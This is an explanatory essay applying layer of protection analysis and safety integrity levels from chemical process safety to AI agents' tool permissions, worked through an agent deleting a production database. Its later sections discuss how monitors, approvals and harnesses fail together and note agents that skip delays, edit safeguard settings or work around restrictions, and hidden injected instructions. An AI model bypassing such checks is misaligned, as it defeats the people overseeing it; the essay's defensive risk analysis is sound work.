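# Assigning assurance levels to AI agent deployments by consequence and independent protection layers

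## Layers of protection, safety integrity levels and AI agents

When a petrol storage tank at a fuel terminal overfills, it can release a cloud of vapour that explodes, as happened at Buncefield in England in 2005. Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry, to decide how many safeguards such a tank needs and how reliable they must be. They estimate how often an overfill would begin and how likely each safeguard is to fail, then calculate how often an explosion would still happen. Companies that run AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software, face a similar decision about what an agent may do alone and how much protection its other actions need.

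*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a typical tank that ships fill with petrol about 50 times a year. Each filling takes about a day. An automatic gauge measures the level, and an operator in the control room watches the reading and tells the ship's crew when to stop.

An overfill can start when the gauge sticks or when an operator opens the valves to the wrong tank, one that is already full. Chambers, who reviewed such studies for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the chance of opening the wrong valves at 1 in 200 fillings. At 50 fillings a year, that would cause 0.25 overfills a year, or one every four years, if nothing else intervened. Engineers call such a failure or action an *initiating event* and state its frequency per year. A *scenario* is the chain from one initiating event to one harmful consequence,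 here from opening the wrong valves to the explosion.

Three things might prevent an overfill on this tank. An alarm sounds when the gauge reads high, a second operator in the field checks the level at set intervals by separate means, and a separate level switch automatically cuts off the flow. Each is a *protection layer*, and an occasion on which a layer has to act is a *demand*. A layer's *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it fails when it has to act. Chambers gives each of the three a PFD of 0.1, so each would miss about one demand in ten. One such layer cuts overfills from one every four years to one every forty, and LOPA multiplies by the PFD of each further layer in the same way.

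The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. The alarm reads the same gauge that the operator watches, so if the gauge sticks, the alarm stays silent, and Chambers gives it no credit in that scenario. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, therefore defines an *independent protection layer* as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario regardless of what started it or what any other layer does. The explosion in this example also requires calm weather, which Chambers assumes for 3% of the time. Engineers call such a probability a *conditional modifier*. It lowers the frequency of harm but is not a protection layer. Chambers offers all these figures as illustrations and insists that each site justify its own.

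### Where the method came from

Chemical companies developed LOPA in the 1990s, largely because they had no agreed way to decide how many layers were enough. The first textbook, *Layer of Protection Analysis* (CCPS, 2001), says that project teams argued over the number and strength of layers and that the loudest or most persistent person occasionally won. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body within AIChE, had sketched a risk-based method in a 1993 guideline on automation, and several companies developed the idea independently. They discussed their versions at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in October 1997 and agreed that the method needed a book.

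Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that some of the method's originators also needed LOPA to argue against some early standards for automatic safety systems. (Bridges and Dowell were two of the originators.) Those standards would have imposed a minimum grade of reliability for a given consequence, with little regard for a plant's other safeguards. A software company that demands human approval for every database command, whatever else protects the database, has the same kind of rule.

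LOPA falls between two other ways of judging risk. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through a plant's design piece by piece, asks what would happen if flow, pressure or level departed from normal, and judges from experience whether the safeguards are sufficient. A full quantitative risk assessment models the failures and their combinations in detail, which takes much more data and labour. Some companies at first used LOPA to pick out the scenarios that needed a full quantitative assessment. CCPS calls the method "semiquantitative" because it uses numbers, but usually only to the nearest power of ten. Bridges and colleagues think engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses. They consider the results accurate to within an order of magnitude, but only when users follow the method's rules, which in their experience users often fail to do.

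### Safety integrity levels

When a plant's existing layers leave too much risk, engineers may add an automatic safety function, and they must then specify how reliable it has to be. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines four grades for this purpose, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs), in its general standard, IEC 61508. Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, gives the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) below for protection systems that act when called on. The risk reduction is the inverse of the PFD.

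| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Chambers sets a target for the tank of one explosion in ten million years, because the blast could reach people outside the site. When five kinds of initiating event are added together, the three layers are not enough to meet this target. The tank needs a further function with a PFD of about 0.0046, which falls in SIL 2.

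These ranges apply to functions that rarely have to act. For functions that act continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead. An agent that works all day may place demands on its safeguards far more often than a ship does on a tank's, so the choice of scale will matter.

A safety integrity level (SIL) belongs to a safety function, though people often assign it to something else. IEC (2004) gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and the blade must stop within one second. The required reliability depends on how severe the injury could be (an amputation or a bruise) and how often people lift the cover. Here the function gets SIL 2, which applies to the switch, circuit, motor and brake working together on that machine.

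According to the IEC explanation reprinted in Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, a "SIL 2" label on a switch means only that the switch can support functions up to that level. Installing it does not by itself achieve the level. Software has no SIL in isolation either. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* explains that "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for software developed with techniques suited to a particular function at that level. By the same reasoning, a language model could not have a SIL on its own. The SIL would have to apply to the function the model helped to perform in a particular deployment.

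### Agents, tool permissions and autonomy

An *agent* is an AI model that acts through software tools, choosing its own steps towards a goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found no agreed definition of the term and defined an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent searches the code, edits files and runs tests until it fixes the fault or gets stuck.

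A *tool permission* allows an agent to carry out one kind of action. Suppose a coding agent has permission to read files, edit them, and delete a production database, the live database that holds a company's customer records. Reading a file changes nothing, though it can expose a password. A bad edit can break the program, but the programmer can usually restore the earlier version. Deleting the database stops the service at once and permanently destroys any records without a backup.

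Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes some of these distinctions. Its documented permission system lets it read files without asking but requires approval for file edits and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. These categories are based on the type of tool and only partly reflect the consequences of an action. Unless the user writes finer rules, a shell command that deletes a database is in the same category as one that runs tests.

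*Autonomy* is how far an agent may act before a person must approve or can intervene. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator is highly autonomous and can do very little, while an agent with many tools has low autonomy if it asks its user before using them. The framework grades autonomy by the user's role, which is, from least to most autonomous agent, operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

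Anthropic's data also show that autonomy and risk can vary separately. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 on both. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A grading method therefore needs to account for both.

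A company can change an agent's autonomy without changing its tools. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required the user to approve each action. According to the current documentation, sessions on several paid plans now start in "auto mode", where a classifier makes most of these decisions instead of the user. This classifier is a *monitor*, meaning any model, rule engine or person that checks an agent's proposed action and allows or blocks it. The new default replaced one protection layer with another for many permissions at once. Whether that made the riskiest permissions safer depends on how often each layer misses a harmful action.

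### Applying the methods to an agent

An agent that means to clear a test database but connects to the production one makes roughly the same mistake as the operator who opened the valves to a full tank. A person's approval, a monitor and a deletion lock on the database may each stop the command before data is lost. In principle, engineers could estimate how often the agent would issue the command, assign each layer a probability of failure on demand (PFD), and calculate how much more protection the agent's permission to delete data requires.

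The result would be an *assurance level*, which states the risk reduction required around one permission in one deployment and the strength of evidence needed to claim it. The same agent with the same permission to delete might need almost no protection on a student's laptop and a great deal at a bank. Engineers could also set the level with a *risk graph*, a decision tree that starts from ratings of the consequence, the exposure to it, the chance of avoiding it and the demand rate. The question is whether LOPA or the risk graph can grade agents' permissions and autonomy well enough for a company to rely on the grades.

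These methods are difficult to apply to AI agents because they were developed for equipment whose failures are mostly random and physical. Valves corrode and sensors wear out, and a plant with enough of them can count the failures and calculate a rate. Bell distinguishes these random hardware failures from systematic faults, which come from mistakes in specification or design and appear under particular inputs or conditions. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) concludes that no method limited to random failures can produce a reliability figure for it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends the objection to machine learning models, which it says have the same limitations and others of their own. If a certain phrasing leads an agent to the wrong database, it may do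 so nearly every time, and the failure rate then depends heavily on how often users write that phrase.

Duplication also protects less well against systematic faults than against random ones. Two parts that fail at random rarely fail together, because the chance of both failing is the product of two small numbers. Bell points out that one error in a shared specification can make both fail together. This is a *common-cause failure*, and two monitors that run on the same language model are an obvious candidate for it. The IEC standard addresses systematic faults mainly through rigorous development. It ranks engineering techniques by SIL and expects more of them at the higher levels.

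The IEC is now revising the standard. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the draft third edition, includes a clarification of scope that treats artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. Part 5, which covers methods for choosing a SIL, changes very little. Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts. Voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026.

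That may be reasonable, because choosing a level and showing that a system meets it are separate tasks. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats the AI system as a black box and sets its level by the consequences of its failure, using the same methods as for any other system. Only the rules for assessing whether it meets that level may have to differ. On this view, a company could work out how much protection a deletion permission needs before anyone could show that a given monitor supplies it. The paper also says that assistance systems normally need no SIL if a human can always override them. A coding agent that asks before every action seems to qualify. But the protection then depends on the person who approves, so the chance of that person approving a bad command must also be estimated.

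LOPA can at least account for failures that are not physical. Chambers treated the human error of the operator at the wrong valves as a probability per opportunity multiplied by the number of opportunities in a year. An agent's mistakes could enter the calculation in the same way, but someone would have to measure their probability under conditions close to the agent's real work, and again whenever the developer replaced the model.

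## A layer of protection analysis of one agent permission, step by step

Suppose a company gives its coding agent permission to delete databases, because its developers create and discard test databases all day. The production database sits on the same storage platform, so the permission covers it too. An analyst can apply layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to this permission much as they would to a petrol tank. All the numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

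The steps come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance that British regulators, companies and trade unions wrote after the Buncefield explosion. Before multiplying anything, an analyst chooses a consequence and decides how often it would be tolerable.

### Choosing a consequence and a tolerable frequency

Deleting the production database stops the service and may also destroy customer records permanently. A company might tolerate an outage every few years but still regard permanent loss as a disaster, so the two need separate targets. This example covers permanent loss, which we assume the company would tolerate once in 10,000 years (0.0001 per year).

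If a vendor's agent runs at 10,000 companies and each one just meets this target, about one of them will lose its records each year. The target therefore looks less strict to the vendor than to a single company, which would expect one such loss in 10,000 years. Fuel sites face the same problem on a smaller scale. They assess each tank separately, but the Health and Safety Executive warns that a site with ten or more tanks may need a separate assessment of their combined risk.

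### Multiplying the layers

For one initiating event, the calculation is:

frequency of harm = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × … × conditional modifiers

The initiating event is the agent issuing a command to delete the production database when the user's task did not call for it. We assume this happens once a year. Three layers could stop the deletion. A person must approve the command, a classifier (a model that sorts commands into harmless and harmful) reviews it, and the storage platform holds every deletion for a few days so that staff can cancel it.

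| Step | Assumed value | Running frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the command | 1 a year | 1 |
| The person approves it anyway | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The classifier misses it | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nobody cancels it during the delay | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The example has no conditional modifiers, so that term equals 1. The result is 0.0001 a year, which meets the target with no margin. Experiments on real approvers and classifiers will show whether 0.1 is a fair guess for either.

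### Turning the gap into a required PFD

Now suppose the storage platform deletes at once, with no delay. Approval and the classifier still cut the frequency from 1 to 0.01 a year, but that is 100 times the target. The missing function must supply the remaining reduction, so its PFD must be at most:

0.0001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.01

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) describes the same step for industrial plants. The gap between the estimated and tolerable frequencies gives the target PFD. Here the target is 0.01, a risk reduction factor of 100, which is on the boundary between safety integrity levels (SILs) 1 and 2.

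The company should therefore specify the required PFD as well as the level, because a function can meet the level and still be too weak. Chambers's petrol tank needed a PFD of about 0.0046. A function with a PFD of 0.009 would also be in SIL 2, but it would allow about twice as many explosions as the target.

### Changing the assumptions

The required PFD depends directly on how often the agent issues the bad command, and also on backups, which the example has so far ignored. Restoring a backup reduces the harm after the deletion has happened, so engineers call it mitigation. Chambers notes that mitigation enters a LOPA calculation in the same way as any other layer. The table gives the PFD that the missing function would need, with approval and the classifier still in place.

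| Out-of-scope deletion commands | Required PFD if no backup works | Required PFD if backups fail 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 0.1 (edge of SIL 1) | No further function needed |
| Once a year | 0.01 (boundary of SIL 1 and 2) | 0.1 (edge of SIL 1) |
| Once a month | 0.0008 (SIL 3) | 0.008 (SIL 2) |
| Once a week | 0.0002 (SIL 3) | 0.002 (SIL 2) |

An agent that makes this mistake monthly would need a SIL 3 function if the company had no working backups. For comparison, the Health and Safety Executive sets SIL 1 as the benchmark for automatic overfill protection on petrol tanks. If the estimate of how often the agent makes this mistake is wrong by a factor of ten, the required SIL changes by one level.

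*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) splits the chance of recovery into the chance of detecting the harm in time and the chance of then repairing it. If the company notices the deletion in time in 95% of cases, and restoring from backups works in 95% of those, it recovers its records about 90% of the time. It fails about 1 time in 10, which is the figure for backups in the table. If the agent's command also deletes the backups, the company can claim no credit for them.

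### What the level applies to

The 0.01 in the example applies to a whole protective function, and the platform's delay is only one part of it. According to the Health and Safety Executive, a layer needs a way to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act in time. A delay alone only postpones the deletion. An alert must also reach someone on duty, who must recognise the mistake and cancel the deletion before the delay ends. If staff miss 1 alert in 20, the function's PFD cannot be below 0.05, however reliable the platform is.

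The model affects a different term, the initiating frequency. If the company switches to a model that issues the bad command a tenth as often, the missing function can have a PFD of 0.1 instead of 0.01. If the company keeps the model but restricts it to reading files, this scenario no longer needs a deletion safeguard. One model can have many permissions that need different levels, so a single level for the model would be meaningless.

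Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, similarly argues that in chemical plants, risk comes from an AI system's authority, meaning what it can change, and not from its capability. An AI system that understands a reactor is not necessarily dangerous, but one that can alter the reactor's settings may be. This is mostly right, though capability still matters in a LOPA because a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, or may find a route to the database that a weaker one would miss.

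### Removing the permission instead

A company has to maintain every layer it adds, and it needs evidence that each one works as well as the calculation assumes. It can avoid much of this work by removing the agent's permission to delete the production database. The delete command then fails however often the agent issues it, unless someone has misconfigured the access controls.

Process engineers generally prefer this approach, which they call inherently safer design. Koelemij explains that they try to eliminate or shrink a hazard before they add layers of protection against it. He finds few equivalents in AI safety, where most safeguards are meant to influence the model's behaviour through training, filters or monitoring.

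Some agent developers work this way. Developers quoted in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) described giving agents only narrowly specified tools, and one had replaced a flexible agent with a predefined workflow. Another limited which tools an agent could use together. For example, the agent would never call Google Search together with a sales database if the database held confidential data that Google Search was not approved to receive.

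Combinations of permissions also limit what a company gains by removing one of them. An agent without permission to delete a database may still be able to delete it by reading the administrator's password from a file and running shell commands. Permissions that look harmless separately may also be dangerous together when they are spread across several agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a company's agents at the design stage, to find those that warrant an approval step or a redesign.

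Staff may also have to do the work that the agent no longer does. Suppose they delete ten old production databases a year by hand and choose the wrong one 1 time in 200, as often as Chambers's operators opened the wrong valves. They would make 0.05 wrong deletions a year. With only the platform's delay to catch these, the company would lose a live database 0.0005 times a year, five times the target. It would still want the delay, and probably a second person's approval. The agent could keep its permission to delete test databases, which is what the developers originally wanted.

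### How often the agent goes wrong

Several inputs to this calculation are hard to obtain for an agent. For example, the assumed frequency of one bad command a year could come from 10,000 tasks a year with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad command in each. To measure that probability, the company would have to observe tens of thousands of realistic tasks just to see a few bad commands.

The number of tasks may also change. The Health and Safety Executive warns that when business changes, a terminal may fill its tanks more often without anyone realising that the LOPA is out of date. A company can increase an agent's workload much faster than a terminal can bring in more ships.

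Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* assumes a fixed chance *h* of a harmful action at each step, so that the chance of at least one in *T* steps is:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

If *h* is 0.001, the chance is about 9.5% over 100 steps and 18% over 200. (The paper states that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but its formula gives slightly less than double.) Autonomy matters here because an agent that works longer between reviews takes more steps before anyone can intervene.

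But a fixed chance per step is a strong assumption. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of an agent's steps depends on what came before. An agent that has mistaken the production database for a test one will probably keep treating it that way. Standard statistical guarantees that assume independent samples therefore do not apply directly. The same instruction can also lead to different plans on different runs.

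Any estimate also needs a defined scope. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model across all its possible uses, because there are too many. It recommends first defining the conditions under which the system should operate. For the deletion permission, that would mean stating which databases, tasks and users the once-a-year figure covers.

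Attackers make the frequency even harder to estimate. Someone who hides instructions in a document that the agent reads can keep trying until one version works. The number of bad commands per year then depends partly on how much that person wants to harm the company, and past records may be of little use in predicting that number.

### Scenarios that nobody lists

The example has one initiating event, but a real system has several, and adding them up can change the answer. Chambers's tank needed a SIL 2 function because of the sum, although no single initiating event required more than SIL 1.

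The Health and Safety Executive advises teams to look for equipment failures, human errors and external events, and to involve the people who fill the tanks. It advises this because a review of real studies found that their lists of initiating events were incomplete, so the teams may have underestimated how often their protection layers would have to act.

An agent can easily produce a scenario that the team overlooked. Suppose it writes a clean-up script, and a programmer approves the script as an ordinary edit. Months later the script runs overnight and deletes the production database. The deletion command never reaches the classifier or the person who approves such commands, so both layers get a PFD of 1. Even if this happens only once in ten years, with the platform's delay as the only protection, the loss frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. That is ten times both the target and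 the contribution of the scenario the company analysed.

So an event that bypasses two layers can matter more than a much more frequent event that has to pass all three. Analysts can use LOPA to calculate the bypassing event's contribution once they have identified it, but they need other kinds of hazard analysis to find it.

### Harms without an agreed target

British analysts can start from published figures for deaths. The Health and Safety Executive treats a scenario that could kill one person as broadly acceptable if it is expected less than once in 100,000 years. For a scenario that could kill 11 to 50 people, the threshold is once in ten million years. More frequent scenarios may still be tolerable, but only if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

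A lost database usually falls outside these categories. According to the same guidance, no national framework exists for financial or reputational risk, and companies decide whether to set such targets at all. A company could start with its own financial loss. If losing the database would cost it £10 million, a frequency of 0.0001 a year corresponds to an average cost of £1,000 a year, which might look acceptable. This calculation leaves out the customers, who may lose records that matter to them and have no say in the target. There is also no agreed tolerable frequency for an agent leaking private data or giving an outsider access to a system.

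Researchers have made more progress on ranking consequences. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's actions by whether the system offers a way to undo them, whether they affect anyone beyond the user, and whether they give another party lasting access. On this scale, deleting something from a store without version history counts as irreversible. Such a ranking could help a company choose which permissions to analyse first, but the company would still have to decide how often it could tolerate each grade of harm.

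### What researchers have published so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full adaptation of LOPA to agents' tool permissions, from a tolerable frequency to a required PFD. Several recent proposals contain parts of one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to this multiplication. It says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", then multiplies the layers' miss rates and corrects the product where the layers do not fail independently. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for safeguards on high-impact generative AI, shows that if a shared fault can disable every detector at once, adding detectors cannot bring the guaranteed miss probability below the probability of that fault. The three layers in the database example must together miss no more than 1 bad command in 10,000, so any fault that disables all three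 would have to be rarer than that. Both calculations give a probability per attack or harmful event, so a company would still need to know how many of these to expect in a year.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) scores each path to failure by multiplying the threat's frequency by its severity and three other factors, then dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, which is close to a risk reduction factor. In the paper's simulated warehouse robot, the controls have an effectiveness of 1.527. If one protection layer supplied all of that, its PFD would be about 0.65, far too weak for SIL 1. The robot's final risk score is 2,563,283, but this is not a measure of money or physical harm. Karim and colleagues intend it only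 for comparisons, so a company could not check it against a tolerable frequency.

The framework from Bensalem and colleagues also gives each layer a probability, but it combines them differently from LOPA. One layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intentions and rules. Another checks whether conditions are suitable for the agent to act, and limits its tools and the time before its next checkpoint. The last controls the action as it happens, for example by keeping a care robot from colliding with a resident. Each layer covers a different requirement, so the system is safe only if all the requirements hold. If each holds with probability 0.99, the framework guarantees an overall probability of at least 0.97, without assuming independence. In LOPA, any one layer can stop the accident, and three independent layers that each miss 1 case in 100 would together miss one in a million. A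 company therefore could not copy probabilities directly from one framework to the other.

Other proposals use no failure probabilities. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, includes checks on whether consequential actions wait for approval or have other constraints, and whether someone can undo them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sketches a diagram of causes, barriers and consequences for losing control of a powerful agent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) draws on a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe control actions instead of counting failures.

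*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents in power systems, autonomous vehicles and robotics, high-performance computing and communication networks. It calls for a shared assurance framework like the graded certification schemes in aviation and car manufacturing, and says the field has yet to build one.

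## What makes a protection layer independent

The calculation for the database multiplied the failure probabilities of the approver, the classifier and the deletion delay, which is correct only if the three fail independently. If one fault can defeat two of them, the true risk is higher than the product. Process engineers therefore test each safeguard before they give it credit in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), and most of their tests also make sense for an agent.

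### The tests for a process plant

Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, list four conditions for a protection layer from IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the general standard IEC 61508. The layer must be specific, which means it is designed to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event. It must be independent, so that no common cause can disable both it and another layer counted in the analysis. It must be dependable, so its designers must address systematic faults as well as random ones. It must also be auditable, so that staff can regularly confirm that it still works, for example by triggering it on purpose.

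AIChE's glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* gives a longer list of seven attributes, including access security and management of change. In a plant, access security mostly means keeping people from tampering with a safeguard, and management of change means reviewing a modification before anyone makes it. An agent with administrator rights could also alter a safeguard, so both attributes matter more in agent deployments than they do for a plant valve.

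The petrol tank's alarm fails the test of independence when the gauge sticks, because the alarm relies on that gauge. Even if the alarm itself has no fault, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) in this scenario is 1. If an operator instead sends petrol to the wrong tank, the gauge still works and analysts can credit the alarm as an independent layer. They therefore have to repeat the test for every initiating event.

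Two layers can also share a part that played no role in starting the scenario. Chambers and Pearson describe two alarms that both depend on closing the same valve. If the valve jams, neither alarm can stop the flow. In other cases one operator has to watch the filling and respond to the alarm, and the analyst must ask whether that person could manage both when something goes wrong.

Adding a second person to check the first does not necessarily help. In one layer of protection analysis (LOPA) that Chambers and Pearson discuss, one operator read a tank level and a second confirmed it. The analysis assigned each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two, giving a combined failure probability of one in a million. But people who work together influence each other, and the British guidance that Chambers and Pearson cite suggests that such a check may barely improve on one operator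 alone. To receive any credit, the check has to be formally required, independent and effective, and it has to leave auditable records.

Strictly, a layer that shares a component gets no credit. IEC 61511 permits an exception if the component is far less likely to fail than the rest of the layer, but Chambers and Pearson think this is hard to demonstrate once systematic faults are included. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that giving no credit is too pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still stops some accidents, and that assuming full independence is too optimistic. It models the shared parts with fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine. This is more accurate but loses much of the simplicity that makes LOPA attractive.

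### How many layers one control system can supply

A plant's control system keeps the process running normally, and companies often also use it for alarms and automatic responses. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains in a company podcast how much credit such a system can receive. His example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst.

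The control system can cause this by failing to regulate the flow. It can also sound an alarm when the tubes get hot, and turn the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow is low. An analysis that counts the failure, the alarm and the turndown has three items that depend on the same system. Marszal, who sits on the committee for the standard, says three is too many.

Under the second edition of IEC 61511, quoted in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016), a control system that isn't built to the safety standard can supply at most two protection layers in a scenario, or one if it also started the scenario. Each of these layers can reduce risk by at most a factor of 10. If the failure of a separate pump causes the low flow, the company can count both the alarm and the minimum flame. If the control system causes it, the company can count only one, and probably not the minimum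 flame, because that function uses the same flow sensor as the failed controller.

Marszal defends the limit with fault trees. Two layers that share only the central processor can still achieve a combined risk reduction of 100, but processor failures prevent them from reaching 1,000. Everything else, including sensors, input cards and output devices, must be separate.

An agent also has something like a control system, a program called a harness that sends text to the model and passes the model's commands to tools. Suppose the harness runs the classifier and displays the request for human approval. A bug in the harness could skip both checks, and the same harness passes the bad command to the tool. Under the process industry's rule, the company could count only one of the two checks as a protection layer. The database loss frequency would then be 1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year, ten times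 the target.

The committee wrote this rule for plant controllers. Nobody has shown that harnesses fail in a similar way, but the rule still seems a sensible default. The company could regain the lost credit by running the classifier on the storage platform, where it would receive every deletion command whatever the harness did.

Marszal warns that a single switch that bypasses several safeguards is a common cause of failure for all of them. A setting that turns off all of an agent's permission checks has the same effect. He also warns that a standby controller is not redundant, because it takes over only when the system detects that the main one has failed. Likewise, a backup monitor that starts when the main monitor crashes does not help if the main monitor is running normally and allows the wrong command.

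### Testing an agent's safeguards

The table applies these tests to nine common safeguards for the deletion scenario. In the table, a system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Scoped credentials are access tokens that work only for certain resources. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent runs its commands. A rule engine is an ordinary program that blocks commands matching fixed rules.

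| Safeguard | Same model as the agent? | Same evidence? | Same credentials or operator? | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | If the same person writes the prompt and sets the task | If it can edit the instruction file |
| Agent's own refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent itself decides |
| Second model as monitor | Sometimes | Often | If one account runs both | If it can edit the monitor's settings |
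| Human approval | No | Often | If the approver also set the task | If it writes the summary that the approver reads |
| Scoped credentials | No | No | If a stronger token is within reach | If it can grant itself rights |
| Sandbox | No | No | If it contains production credentials | If it can alter the sandbox's settings |
| Rule engine | No | Partly, the text of the command | If one team maintains the agent and the rules | If it can edit the rules |
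| Enforced delay | No | Sometimes, the text of the alert | If the approver also handles the alert | If its token can skip the delay |
| Backups | No | No | If one token covers database and backups | If it can delete or overwrite them |

The system prompt and the agent's refusals fail for the same reason as the alarm on the stuck gauge. If the agent has mistaken the production database for a test one, an instruction never to delete production data does not stop it, because it treats the data as test data. These safeguards are still useful because they reduce the initiating frequency. If the company measured how often the agent issues a bad command with the system prompt in place, that figure already includes the prompt's benefit, and counting the prompt as a layer would count that benefit twice.

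The independence of a second model is harder to judge. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, warn that language models can make similar errors when they share an underlying model, training data or context, so their agreement overstates their reliability. In a molecule-design study they discuss, every model tested underestimated the same quantity, and no reweighting of the models' answers could remove the error. Choosing a monitor from another developer helps only in part because, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, leading models share much of their training data and the monitor still examines the same plan.

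The clearest case is a model that checks its own work. Samani and Atkeson describe a study in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks and then judged whether the plans were valid. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. A protection layer with that failure rate would have a PFD of about 0.84 and provide almost no protection. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show how many invalid plans a current model would accept. It also doesn't show how much of the problem came from self-checking, since a different model of that period might have accepted just as many.

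A protection layer's independence may depend more on where it gets its evidence than on which model it uses. Suppose an agent plans a deletion through a connection that is labelled "test" but leads to the production database. The agent, the monitor and the human approver all read the label and conclude that the deletion is harmless. A monitor that asked the storage platform which database the command would reach could catch the mistake, even if it ran on the same model as the agent. The credit a monitor deserves also depends on the initiating event. One that catches honest mistakes may deserve no credit against an attacker whose hidden instructions reach both the agent and the monitor.

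A human approver does not share a model with the agent but often relies on the agent's description of what it is about to do. A user who named the wrong database in the task will probably also approve its deletion. If the same person later receives the alert from the deletion delay, they may dismiss it because they remember approving the command. The delay would then add little protection, even though the platform worked as designed.

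Scoped credentials, sandboxes and rule engines avoid most of these problems because they do not depend on a model's judgement. Samani and Atkeson call such a safeguard an independently verified mechanism, meaning that it works whatever the model produces. In the block puzzle, a conventional program checked plans against the rules and approved only valid ones, however many invalid plans GPT-4 proposed.

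This kind of mechanism protects only against what its designers anticipated. A rule engine might block the command that drops a database but allow a script that deletes the database's files. Scoped credentials cover more routes because the platform checks the token for every request, but they don't help if the agent finds an administrator's token elsewhere. Samani and Atkeson add that a monitor acting during execution must hand over to a fallback early enough for the fallback to prevent the harm. A monitor that raises an alarm after the deletion has finished would not meet this condition.

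A safeguard can also be less independent of the agent when the same people maintain both. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists management systems, logic, utilities and the human interface among the things that control and protection functions may share. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, advises extra care where one team maintains both functions, and recommends separate documentation, teams and procedures. It also notes that engineers change control systems far more often than safety systems. Software companies often keep the settings for their safeguards in the same repository as the program code. A coding agent that frequently edits this repository may loosen a rule that limits deletion while fixing something else, and a hurried programmer may approve the change.

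### When the agent can change a layer

Suppose the storage platform has an option to delete a database immediately, and the agent's token permits it to use that option. The agent no longer has to wait for the delay, so the delay gets a PFD of 1:

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 losses a year

This is 100 times the target. The delay still works for everyone else, and a test of it would find nothing wrong.

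Even if the agent used the option for only 1 in 20 of its bad commands, the delay's effective PFD would be about 0.06 and the loss frequency about 0.0006 a year, still six times the target. The 1 in 20 figure may be too low, because an agent is most likely to skip a delay when the delay prevents it from finishing its task, and deployed agents have worked around restrictions for similar reasons. Removing the option from the token is much easier than estimating how often the agent would use it.

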